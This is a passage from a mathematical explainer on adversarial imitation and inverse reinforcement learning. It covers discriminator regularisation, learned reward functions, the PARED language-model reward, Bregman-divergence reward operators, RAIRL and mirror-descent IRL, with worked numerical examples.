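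*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) reports large improvements over earlier adversarial methods in learning skills such as running, including from raw video, and combines the bottleneck with adversarial IRL to learn rewards that transfer to new settings. But the bottleneck limits only how much information the discriminator uses, not whether that information is relevant. If the expert's videos have a slightly different colour tint from the robot's, telling them apart by tint may take the least information, and nothing in the bottleneck makes the discriminator use the robot's posture instead.

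Blondé and colleagues say they left the bottleneck out of their comparison because later work had shown that it amounts to label smoothing. With smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the best discriminator outputs $0.9$ times the true probability plus $0.1$ times its complement. A correct output of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and the log ratio falls from 4.60 to 2.11. An error of 0.01 in the output then changes the log ratio by about 0.1, instead of by 0.7 or more. However, the log ratio can never exceed 2.20, even with unlimited data. This bias disappears when the learner matches the expert, because a correct output of ½ stays at ½.

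C-GAIL, a 2024 method, uses control theory to address the oscillation of a learner that chases a moving reward. Chirra and colleagues list it among methods that improve the discriminator's loss function. A toy model shows the effect of damping. Let $x$ be how much too often the learner goes left, and $y$ the extra reward for going left. The policy follows the reward, so $\dot x = y$, and the discriminator lowers the reward for going left when the learner does it too often, so $\dot y = -x$. Both quantities then oscillate forever. Adding a term that pulls the reward back towards zero, $\dot y = -x-ky$, damps the oscillation. With $k=1$, each full cycle reduces the swing by 97%.

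Damping doesn't change where the spiral ends. If the demonstrations overstate the expert's frequency of going left by 0.05, the discriminator counteracts $x-0.05$, and the learner's frequency settles exactly 0.05 too high.

### Scoring behaviour with a generative model

Another approach replaces the ordinary classifier with a model that could also generate behaviour. DRAIL (2024) uses a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise step by step. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with *flow matching*, a closely related method that learns a velocity at each point that moves noise towards the data.

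Such a model can score behaviour because its training loss is small on pairs that resemble its training data. Wan and colleagues train one network on both the expert's and the learner's pairs, with a label saying which is which. To score a pair, they compute its loss under the expert label, $L_E$, and under the learner label, $L_\pi$. The discriminator is then

$$D=\frac{e^{-L_E/\tau}}{e^{-L_E/\tau}+e^{-L_\pi/\tau}},$$

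and the log ratio is simply $(L_\pi-L_E)/\tau$. They say that the temperature $\tau$ keeps $D$ away from 0 and 1, but they set it to 0.1, which multiplies every difference by ten. A pair with losses of 0.3 and 0.8 gets $D = 0.993$, compared with 0.62 at a temperature of 1. So the chosen temperature makes saturation worse.

A richer model can reduce systematic error if an ordinary network is too simple to describe an expert who does the same thing in several ways, but it doesn't supply data where there are none. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their discriminator may extrapolate poorly when the policy drifts away from the demonstrations. They therefore also have the generative model propose an action in every state the learner visits, and train the learner to copy it. The combined method outperformed strong baselines on six robot benchmarks, with a larger advantage when demonstrations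 were few or noisy. Neither the reward nor the proposed actions did comparably well alone, so the discriminator accounts for only part of the improvement.

One can also fit a reward to the demonstrations once and then freeze it, instead of refitting it as the learner changes. *Random expert distillation* trains a network to predict a random network's outputs on the expert's data. Its predictions are good near the demonstrations and poor elsewhere, so a small prediction error can indicate expert-like behaviour. NEAR, from 2025, fits energy functions to demonstrations with different amounts of added noise, freezes them, and switches to those fitted with less noise as the learner improves.

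The added noise helps when the learner is far from the expert. Take the expert who walks at speeds between 0 and 1, with the logarithm of the expert's density as the reward. This reward is minus infinity at speeds of both 3 and 3.5. Blurring the expert's speeds with noise of standard deviation 1 changes the rewards to −3.84 and −5.12, so slowing down raises the reward. But the reward at a speed of 1.3, which the expert never reaches, is then only 0.29 lower than at 0.5, so the learner needs a sharper reward later on.

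Freezing has a disadvantage that more demonstrations don't remove, which is that a reward based only on the expert's density doesn't change with how often the learner already does something. If an expert steers left 60% of the time and right 40%, the log densities are −0.51 and −0.92, and a learner that maximises log density always steers left. In this one-step case, an entropy bonus with weight 1 restores the 60–40 split. Over many steps, though, a bonus for random actions doesn't generally make the learner visit each state as often as the expert does.

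### A search for better reward functions

Chirra and colleagues left the discriminator alone and looked for a better way to convert its log ratio $\ell$ into a reward. They started from four known formulas and had a language model combine the better ones into new candidates. For each of 200 candidates, they trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and measured the *Wasserstein distance* between its behaviour and the expert's, which is the least average distance one has to move one set of samples to turn it into the other. The winner was

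$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,(\tanh \ell+1)=\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

| Log ratio $\ell$ (AIRL's reward) | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

The discovered reward always lies between 0 and 1, so even a badly overestimated ratio can't dominate the return. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 instead of 0.98, the discovered reward rises by 0.01, while GAIL's rises by 0.69. But very poor behaviour and merely poor behaviour both earn almost nothing, so a learner that starts far from the expert gets little guidance.

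On the search game, the new function reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the return by 12.5% relative to GAIL. It also did better than the known formulas on two other games. On simulated robots, it had the best mean score but a slightly lower median than AIRL's log ratio.

The derivative rule used earlier for GAIL and AIRL suggests that the reward function Chirra and colleagues discovered corresponds to a valid f-divergence, although they say it does not and so has no theoretical guarantee. For the divergence $\sum q\,f(u)$ with $u=p/q$, minus the derivative with respect to $q$ is $uf'(u)-f(u)$, whose slope in $u$ is $uf''(u)$. Any reward $r(u)$ that rises with the density ratio $u$ therefore reduces the f-divergence with $f''(u)=r'(u)/u$, which is positive, so $f$ is convex. The discovered reward rises with the ratio, so it has the same idealised justification as GAIL's.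 FAIRL's reward does not always rise with the ratio, and it performed much worse than the other formulas in Orsini and colleagues' first large sweep.

The choice of regulariser mattered more than this. Chirra and colleagues ran both rewards on the three games, using regulariser settings from Orsini and colleagues. A score of 1 means expert performance.

| Regulariser | Discovered reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
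| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

In these games, GAIL scored highest with no regulariser and lowest with spectral normalisation, which had performed best overall in the 2021 study. That study tuned its settings on robots, so they may suit the games badly. Either way, the ranking of regularisers from one kind of task doesn't carry over to another.

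### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the reward

The discriminator's accuracy, the share of samples it labels correctly, is an unreliable way to monitor training because the learner improves by comparing its own options, and accuracy doesn't measure those comparisons. Suppose $D$ is 0.99 on everything the expert does and 0.01 on everything the learner does. Accuracy is then 100%, but the learner gets the same reward whatever it does. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since it falls to 50% both when the learner matches the expert and when the discriminator has learned nothing.

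Zhu and Wang (2026) ran into the first problem in *TAD* while training a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model initially succeeded in 26.2% of its attempts to place objects on a plate. A discriminator that saw states and actions soon reached about 99.8% accuracy, but the model's success rate after training was 25.4%. When they weakened the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy, the success rate stayed at about 26%. Each success rate comes from 256 attempts, so differences of a point or two are noise.

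A later version of the discriminator, with an accuracy of about 78%, also brought no improvement at first. When Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, a run with the same discriminator recipe reached 68.8%. They caution that the runs also differed in other ways. Still, training both failed and succeeded with discriminators of similar accuracy.

This later discriminator takes only the arm's eight joint positions as input, so an arm that made all the right movements with an empty gripper could earn full reward. The best run still reached 76.6%, perhaps because the model could already do the task sometimes, and moving more like its teacher made its grasps more reliable. Expecting the same from a learner that had never picked anything up would be risky.

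In *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), GAIL produced a poor player even though its training metrics looked good. The task is a two-player table game in which players hit a ball with pegs moved by magnets under the board. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, as one would expect if the learner were close to the expert. But the agent drifted passively towards the centre of the board. Playing against itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode and 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 0.102 and 16% for behaviour cloning.

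The researchers then took states from expert play, varied only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the discriminator's log-odds. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), so the discriminator had ranked the distances in a sensible order. However, the log-odds changed by only 0.09 over the whole sweep, which kept $D$ between 0.50 and 0.52.

A narrow reward range is not necessarily a problem by itself, since without an entropy bonus, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. It becomes a problem when other variations in the reward are larger. The size of the actions is a likely source of such variation. The expert's commands stayed within ±0.2 metres per second, while the learner could go up to ±1.0 and did so on 99.65% of its steps. Sohm and colleagues acknowledge this confound and do not attribute the poor play to the narrow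 range.

The same figures also cast doubt on whether the discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% was as healthy as it looked. If the discriminator saw these commands unscaled, it could have been right almost every time by labelling anything faster than 0.5 metres per second as the learner. Its actual accuracy would then mean that it was too weak to use an obvious difference. The researchers stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%, and this stabilisation measure may have contributed to the weakness.

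### Adversarial rewards for language models

A language model's responses vary so much that a discriminator reading raw text could separate two authors by some trivial habit of style. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, avoid this with a very restricted discriminator. Their system, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. Logistic regression then separates demonstrations from the model's responses using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is $\log D$, minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model.

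This makes 44 weights, few enough to fit from a few hundred demonstrations and to inspect one by one. The paper proves that an output of ½ for every response is optimal exactly when the averages of all 44 quantities match. Suppose the expert's harmlessness scores are 7 and 9, equally often. A learner that scores 4 on 5% of its responses, 9 on 20% and 8 on the rest has the same average and the same average square. If these scores are unrelated to the other features, and the learner matches the expert on those features, PARED can't distinguish the learner from the expert, even though one in twenty of the learner's responses is less safe than anything in the demonstrations. PARED also can't detect a factual error that affects none of the eight numbers.

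Rewards that classified well were again not very useful. Wiliński and colleagues measured classification by the *AUC*, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random response from the model, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.83 for demonstrations written for adults and 0.91 for those written for children. But when they used the reward to pick the best of 16 responses from one model, a judge preferred the pick to a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children, excluding ties. The researchers suggest that the 16 responses were often too similar for selection to help much.

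The reward did better as a training signal. The main experiments used a three-billion-parameter model and 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. After ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the model beat its original version in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%, while training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. With a second model family, training directly on the scores reached 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED. All these figures depend on one automated judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

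The same study tested freezing the reward. The initial discriminator gave longer responses higher scores. When the researchers froze it, the fine-tuned model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The KL penalty did not prevent this. The AUC fell to 0.08, so the model's responses usually scored higher than the expert's, and the win rate dropped to 58.1%. When the researchers regularly refitted the discriminator on the model's recent responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

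Removing length from the features also solved the problem. Without it, the frozen reward reached a win rate of 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%, so most of the benefit of refitting disappeared. When training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, removing length raised the refitted reward's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. In these runs, omitting length did less harm than giving the policy a feature it could exploit. Feature matching doesn't explain all of the gains, because when training started from the fine-tuned model, the win rate rose even as the model's features moved further from those of the demonstrations.

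Wiliński and colleagues also describe two systems that use adversarial rewards for tasks with right and wrong answers. VARL, from 2026, combines a discriminator with a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer, and uses the discriminator's score only for outputs that pass the check. In its story-writing experiments, discriminators that read the raw stories relied on length and destabilised training, while summarised features gave more stable results. The verifier catches some of the errors the discriminator misses, because it rejects a wrong answer even when the output resembles an expert's.

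RARO, introduced in 2025, trains a model to reason from expert demonstrations without a verifier. It jointly trains a critic that compares the expert's answer with the model's. If the critic can't assess the reasoning, a fluent but wrong argument may receive as much reward as a correct one, and refitting the critic helps only if it can learn to detect the mistake.

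## How does a Bregman divergence single out one reward for each policy?

Instead of weakening the discriminator, we can restrict the reward to a form that always corresponds to a policy. AIRL's ideal score, $\log\pi_E$, has this form and is one case of a general rule. Once we choose a convex function to regularise the learner, the rule gives each policy a reward under which only that policy is optimal. The proof uses the *Bregman divergence*, a measure of distance between policies.

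### The gap above a tangent

Take a convex function $\Omega$, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and draw its tangent at a point $q$. The graph never dips below the tangent. The Bregman divergence is the height of the graph above the tangent at another point $p$:

$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,q)=\Omega(p)-\Omega(q)-\langle\nabla\Omega(q),\,p-q\rangle.$$

Here $\nabla\Omega$ is the slope of $\Omega$ in each direction, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at 1 is the line $2x-1$. At $x=3$, the curve is at 9 and the line is at 5, so the gap is 4, which is the squared distance between 1 and 3.

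For policies, $p$ and $q$ are lists of action probabilities in one state. Write $\|p\|^2$ for the sum of the squared probabilities. The function $\Omega(p)=\tfrac12(\|p\|^2-1)$ gives half the squared distance, $\tfrac12\|p-q\|^2$. Negative Shannon entropy, $\Omega(p)=\sum_a p_a\log p_a$, has slope $\log q_a+1$ at $q$, so

$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\log p_a-\sum_a q_a\log q_a-\sum_a(\log q_a+1)(p_a-q_a)=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

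The terms in $q_a\log q_a$ cancel, as do the ones, because both lists sum to 1. What remains is the KL divergence.

These two divergences treat rare actions differently. If the expert presses left with probability 0.001 and the learner with probability 0.05, KL(learner ‖ expert) is 0.148 and half the squared distance is 0.0024. If the expert never presses left, the KL divergence is infinite, while half the squared distance rises only to 0.0025.

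### From action values to a policy

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace the entropy bonus of earlier methods with any *strongly convex* $\Omega$, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The agent earns its reward minus $\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ at each step. If its actions in a state have values $Q$, the best score it can get there is

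$$\Omega^*(Q)=\max_p\big[\langle p,Q\rangle-\Omega(p)\big].$$

This is the *convex conjugate* of $\Omega$, and its gradient is the policy that achieves the maximum. Suppose the agent takes some action 73% of the time and we raise that action's value by a tiny amount. The agent's score rises by 73% of that amount, and adjusting the policy adds almost nothing because it was already optimal. The slope of $\Omega^*$ with respect to an action's value is therefore that action's probability.

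For negative Shannon entropy, the conjugate is $\Omega^*(Q)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$, and its gradient is the softmax. The function $\tfrac12(\|p\|^2-1)$ is the negative of the *Tsallis entropy* with parameter $q=2$, one of a family of alternatives to Shannon entropy. The gradient of its conjugate is the *sparsemax*, which can give an action zero probability. With two actions whose values differ by $g$, the better action has probability $(1+g)/2$ under the sparsemax, capped at 1.

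| Difference in value | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

In a *regularised Markov decision process*, a state's value is $V(s)=\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))$, where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ as before. Geist and colleagues prove that exactly one policy is optimal, because $\Omega$ is strongly convex. With either of these regularisers, only the uniformly random policy is therefore optimal for a constant reward.

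Regularisation makes the agent earn less of the original reward. Geist and colleagues bound this loss by the range of $\Omega$ divided by $1-\gamma$. In the corridor with $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 6.93 for Shannon entropy and 2.5 for the Tsallis regulariser. The actual losses are smaller. The Tsallis agent presses right with probability 0.90, 1 and 0.95 in cells 1, 2 and 3. It earns 7.67 of the possible 8.1, and the Shannon agent earns 5.63.

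### The reward operator

Geist and colleagues also described how to recover a reward from a policy. Their method finds action values $Q_E$ at which the gradient of $\Omega^*$ equals the expert's policy, then sets $r=Q_E-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Omega^*(Q_E(s',\cdot))]$. Computing this reward requires the transition probabilities, and $\Omega^*$ has no known formula for most regularisers.

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems. They take $Q_E=\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)$, which always yields the expert's policy, and then apply reward shaping with the potential $\Omega^*(Q_E)$, which cancels the term for the next state. The result is a *reward operator* that needs only $\Omega$ and its gradient:

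$$\psi_\pi(s,a)=\nabla\Omega(\pi)(a)-\langle\pi,\nabla\Omega(\pi)\rangle+\Omega(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ on the right stands for the action probabilities in state $s$. Only the first term depends on the action. The other two shift the reward of every action in the state equally.

Suppose a learner with policy $\pi$ receives the reward $\psi_{\pi_E}$ and pays the regulariser $\Omega(\pi)$. Averaged over its own actions, its score in a state is

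$$\langle\pi,\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)\rangle-\langle\pi_E,\nabla\Omega(\pi_E)\rangle+\Omega(\pi_E)-\Omega(\pi)=-D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E).$$

Adding up the discounted steps gives the whole objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\psi_{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t D_\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

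A Bregman divergence is never negative, so the best possible total is zero. The expert's policy achieves this total, and no other policy does, because a regularised problem has only one optimal policy. This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities.

The expectation is over states the learner visits, so a learner that can't copy the expert everywhere can improve its score by staying in states where the expert is easy to copy. Like a learner with the reward $\log D$, it can also gain by ending an episode early.

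### Rewards for rare actions

For Shannon entropy, the first term of $\psi$ is $\log\pi(a\mid s)+1$ and the other two add up to $-1$, so $\psi=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, as in AIRL. For the Tsallis regulariser,

$$\psi=\pi(a\mid s)-\tfrac12\big(1+\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|^2\big),$$

which with two actions is simply $-(1-\pi(a\mid s))^2$. It always lies between −1 and 0.

This affects what happens when the demonstrations are scarce, as in the earlier example of 16 recorded visits to cell 2 of the corridor.

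| Estimated probability of left | Shannon reward for left | Tsallis reward for left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.149 (correct) | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| 0.0625 (one press in 16) | −2.77 | −0.88 |
| 0 (no presses in 16) | −∞ | −1 |

The Tsallis reward can be at most 0.28 too low here, so it can't give the learner huge penalties. But smaller reward errors don't make the final policy more accurate. By the proof above, a learner that fully optimises either reward with its matching regulariser will copy the estimated policy exactly. If the estimated probability of left is zero, the learner never presses left with either regulariser.

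### The adversarial version

In practice, the expert's policy is unknown. Jeon and colleagues therefore learn the reward with a classifier, in a method called *regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (RAIRL). Its discriminator has log-odds $r(s,a)-\psi_\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $r$ is the reward network being trained. With Shannon entropy this is AIRL. Write $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ for the two policies' densities over state-action pairs. The best reward against a given learner is then

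$$\hat r(s,a)=\psi_\pi(s,a)+\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Once the learner matches the expert, the log ratio is zero and the reward is $\psi_{\pi_E}$. Until then, the classifier's estimate of the density ratio enters the reward in full.

Jeon and colleagues argue that each policy update is conservative. They write the update as minimizing the sum of the Bregman divergence from the previous policy and the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's visits. However, this KL divergence requires the log ratio for the new policy, and the classifier fitted the ratio for the *previous* one. The derivation therefore omits a term that rewards moving away from the previous policy, which is the KL divergence of the new policy's visits from the old policy's. In a one-step problem with Shannon entropy, this term exactly cancels the Bregman divergence, and the learner reaches the expert's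 policy in one update.

That jump is harmless when the classifier is perfect, but the Tsallis version can overshoot. In the notation of Jeon and colleagues, the regulariser has a weight $\lambda$, and for $q=2$ it is $\lambda(\|\pi\|^2-1)$. Suppose the expert presses right with probability 0.9, the learner starts at 0.5, and each update fully optimises an exact reward. With $\lambda=1$, the learner switches to always pressing right, then to always pressing left, and keeps alternating. With $\lambda=5$, its probability of pressing right rises to 0.61, then 0.70, and on towards 0.9, because a larger $\lambda$ limits each update. RAIRL makes smaller updates than full optimisation would, which should also reduce the overshooting.

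### RAIRL's experiments

Jeon and colleagues compared two kinds of reward network. The first can output any number. The second contains a separate model of the expert's policy, uses the known form of $\psi$ to compute a reward from that model's probabilities, and adds a learned baseline for each state. They ran every experiment five times.

The first task was a single choice among four actions. One expert chose them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and both networks recovered $\psi_{\pi_E}$ for all five regularisers tested. A second expert used only the last two actions, with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔. The unrestricted network gave wrong rewards for the two unused actions, because by the end of training neither the expert nor the learner was taking them. The policy-based network got these rewards right, because its probabilities must sum to 1 and those of the two used actions already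 do. The same constraint would also give a probability near zero to an action that was missing from the expert's data only by chance.

One of the five regularisers, based on the sine function, isn't convex when there are three or more actions. If the expert always takes the first of three actions, a learner that takes the three with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a "divergence" from the expert of −0.003, so it scores better than the expert. The uniqueness proof doesn't cover this regulariser, although RAIRL did well with it here.

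The second task, Bermuda World, has a two-dimensional space, eight directions of movement and three targets. The expert heads for each target with a probability inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance. Starting midway between the outer targets, it goes straight ahead 44% of the time and takes each diagonal 28% of the time. With 1,000 demonstrations, both networks led to similar policies during training. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards came closer to the expert when the reward came from the policy-based network. Rewards learned with $\lambda$ at 5 or 10 also worked better than those learned with $\lambda=1$. At best, RAIRL came about as close to the expert as behaviour cloning did. The new agents trained in the original environment, so this doesn't test transfer.

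On four simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations each, RAIRL matched the expert's score on three but did not reach it on the ant within two million steps. The researchers compared Tsallis regularisers with $q=1$ (Shannon entropy), $q=1.5$ and $q=2$. Scores on the three easier robots were similar, but $q=2$ usually brought the policy closest to the expert's and $q=1$ left it furthest away, whichever of three divergences they used to measure the distance. These differences may partly reflect the strength of the regulariser. The paper lists one value of $\lambda$ per robot, but for a continuous action $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a density, which can be far greater than 1, so the same $\lambda$ can make the regulariser much stronger at $q=2$ than at $q=1$.

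New agents trained on the finished robot rewards did not get properly closer to the expert. Jeon and colleagues blame the densities, which they believe make training noisy. Their settings allowed a standard deviation as low as 0.01, at which the density of a three-dimensional action peaks at about 63,000. Densities that large could explain the failure at $q=2$. At $q=1$ the reward depends on the logarithm of the density, which may instead have had too little effect. The listed values of $\lambda$ were 0.0001 and 0.000001. If $\lambda$ scaled $\psi$ as in the paper's formulas, the rewards of two actions whose log densities differ by 5 would differ by at most 0.0005. Near $D=½$, an error of 0.01 in the discriminator's output changes the reward by 0.04, 80 times as much.

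### In what sense is the reward unique?

In *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the problem ill-posed, with many valid rewards, and then describe the operator as "providing a unique IRL solution". Both descriptions are correct if "unique" means that the formula returns one reward for each policy, even though other rewards also explain the expert. Jeon and colleagues show that shaping gives some of these other rewards, but say they have not proved that it gives all of them.

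With the Tsallis regulariser, a Bregman divergence does not single out one reward for each policy. In a one-step problem, an expert will always press right if the reward for right exceeds the reward for left by at least 1. The operator returns a difference of exactly 1, the smallest that fits. Shaping can't turn that into another valid difference, such as 5, because in a one-step problem it adds the same amount to the reward for both actions.

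The operator selects one of the possible rewards by convention. The expert's average of $\psi_{\pi_E}$ in each state equals $\Omega(\pi_E)$, so the expert's expected reward after subtracting the regulariser is zero in every state, and every state has a value of zero. This corresponds to setting $v=0$ in the family of rewards that Cao and colleagues described. The reward therefore encodes the expert's policy and need not equal the reward the expert was pursuing, so it transfers to the rewired corridor no better than AIRL's advantage does.

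The reward also depends on the choice of $\Omega$, which can't be determined from the demonstrations. For an expert who presses the right-hand of two buttons with probability 0.9 in a one-step problem, the rewards for the buttons differ by 2.20 under Shannon entropy and by 0.80 under the Tsallis regulariser. Each reward reproduces the expert's policy only in a learner with the matching regulariser. A Tsallis learner given the Shannon reward always presses the right-hand button, while a Shannon learner given the Tsallis reward presses it with probability 0.69.

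The convention is still useful for imitation. Han and colleagues point out that each policy the learner can represent corresponds to exactly one reward of this form, and that applying $\nabla\Omega^*$ to that reward returns the policy. An algorithm can therefore control how far the reward moves in one round by controlling how far the corresponding policy moves.

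## How does mirror descent limit each change in the reward?

*Mirror descent* is gradient descent that measures the length of each step with a Bregman divergence instead of ordinary distance. Han and colleagues use it to move the learner's target policy, and with it the reward, only part of the way towards each new estimate of the expert.

### Why ordinary gradient steps suit probabilities badly

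Suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the third action has a loss of 1 while the others have a loss of 0. The gradient of the expected loss is (0, 0, 1), so a gradient step of size 0.5 leads to (0.7, 0.2, −0.4), which is not a probability distribution. *Projected gradient descent* then moves to the nearest probability distribution, which is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The policy now never takes the third action, and the Shannon reward for that action, $\log\pi$, is minus infinity.

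Ordinary distance also treats equal changes in probability alike, even when they change the reward by very different amounts. Lowering a probability from 0.50 to 0.49 changes its Shannon reward by 0.02, while lowering one by the same amount, from 0.011 to 0.001, changes it by 2.40.

For a cost $F$ and a convex function $\Omega$, mirror descent chooses the next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big[\eta\,\langle\nabla F(\pi_t),\pi\rangle+D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big].$$

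*Projected gradient descent and mirror descent* (Farina, 2025) describes this as a compromise between moving as far as possible in the direction that lowers the cost and staying near the current point. The step size $\eta$ sets the balance. If $\Omega$ is half the sum of squares, the rule is projected gradient descent. If $\Omega$ is negative Shannon entropy, the rule multiplies each probability by $e^{-\eta\nabla F}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, this gives (0.73, 0.21, 0.06), which is already a valid probability distribution.

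Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin set out the method in a 1983 book, in a form that explains its name. It maps the current point into a second, "mirror" space, takes the gradient step there, and maps the result back:

$$\nabla\Omega(\pi_{t+1})=\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)-\eta\,\nabla F(\pi_t).$$

In IRL, the mirror space is a space of rewards, because $\nabla\Omega(\pi)$ is the reward that corresponds to $\pi$, up to a constant in each state. Mirror descent therefore takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward and converts the result back into a policy. Nemirovski (2012), in *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, dates the general scheme to 1979. Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, showed that mirror descent produces the same sequence of points as the minimisation above.

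Choosing the right $\Omega$ matters most when there are many actions. The worst-case guarantee for ordinary gradient steps depends on the gradient's Euclidean length, which can be $\sqrt n$ times its largest entry when there are $n$ actions. With entropy as $\Omega$, the guarantee depends on the largest entry and on $\sqrt{\log n}$. Beck and Teboulle show that it can be better by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which is 33 for 10,000 actions. Their theorem applies to a fixed cost function, but in adversarial imitation the cost changes every round.

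### The update for an uncertain expert

Han and colleagues assume that the learner has only a sequence of estimates of the expert's policy, $\hat\pi_1, \hat\pi_2, \dots$, one per round. These may come from any estimation method and may fluctuate forever, as long as they stay in some neighbourhood of the expert's policy. In round $t$, the loss of a policy is its total discounted divergence from the current estimate $\hat\pi_t$, over the states that the policy visits.

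In a single state, the cost is $F_t(\pi)=D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)$. Differentiating the definition of the Bregman divergence gives

$$\nabla F_t(\pi_t)=\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t).$$

If we write out $D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)-D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, the two copies of $\Omega(\pi)$ cancel. What remains is $\langle\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t),\pi\rangle$ plus terms that don't depend on $\pi$. So we can replace the gradient term in the mirror-descent rule with this difference of divergences. Collecting terms gives the update of Han and colleagues:

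$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\pi\Big[\eta_t\,D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)+(1-\eta_t)\,D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big].$$

The first term moves the target towards the estimated expert, and the second keeps it near the current policy. At $\eta_t=1$, the second term has no effect, so the target is the estimated expert.

To solve this, we set the derivative to zero:

$$\eta_t\big(\nabla\Omega(\pi_{t+1})-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t)\big)+(1-\eta_t)\big(\nabla\Omega(\pi_{t+1})-\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)\big)=0,$$

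$$\nabla\Omega(\pi_{t+1})=(1-\eta_t)\,\nabla\Omega(\pi_t)+\eta_t\,\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_t).$$

Because probabilities must sum to 1, the same constant can be added to every action's reward, but this doesn't change the output of $\nabla\Omega^*$. The new target's reward is therefore a weighted average of the current policy's reward and the estimated reward, up to a constant in each state. If the estimated reward is 2 higher for action $a$ than for action $b$, and the current policy's reward is the same for both, a step with $\eta=0.1$ makes the difference 0.2.

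The learner then receives the reward corresponding to $\pi_{t+1}$ and improves its policy by regularised reinforcement learning. Since $\pi_{t+1}$ is itself a policy, a learner that could copy it exactly in every state would not need the reward. Reinforcement learning helps when exact copying is impossible, because it accounts for the states an imperfect copy will lead to.

### Geometric and ordinary averages

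With Shannon entropy, $\nabla\Omega(\pi)=\log\pi+1$, so the update averages log-probabilities. The new target is a normalised geometric mixture,

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_t(a)^{1-\eta}\,\hat\pi_t(a)^{\eta}.$$

With the $q=2$ Tsallis regulariser, $\nabla\Omega(\pi)=\pi$, so the update is an ordinary average of probabilities. The table shows one step with $\eta=0.25$ from a uniform policy.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
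|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Estimated expert | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| New target, Shannon | 0.426 | 0.312 | 0.262 |
| New target, Tsallis | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.275 |

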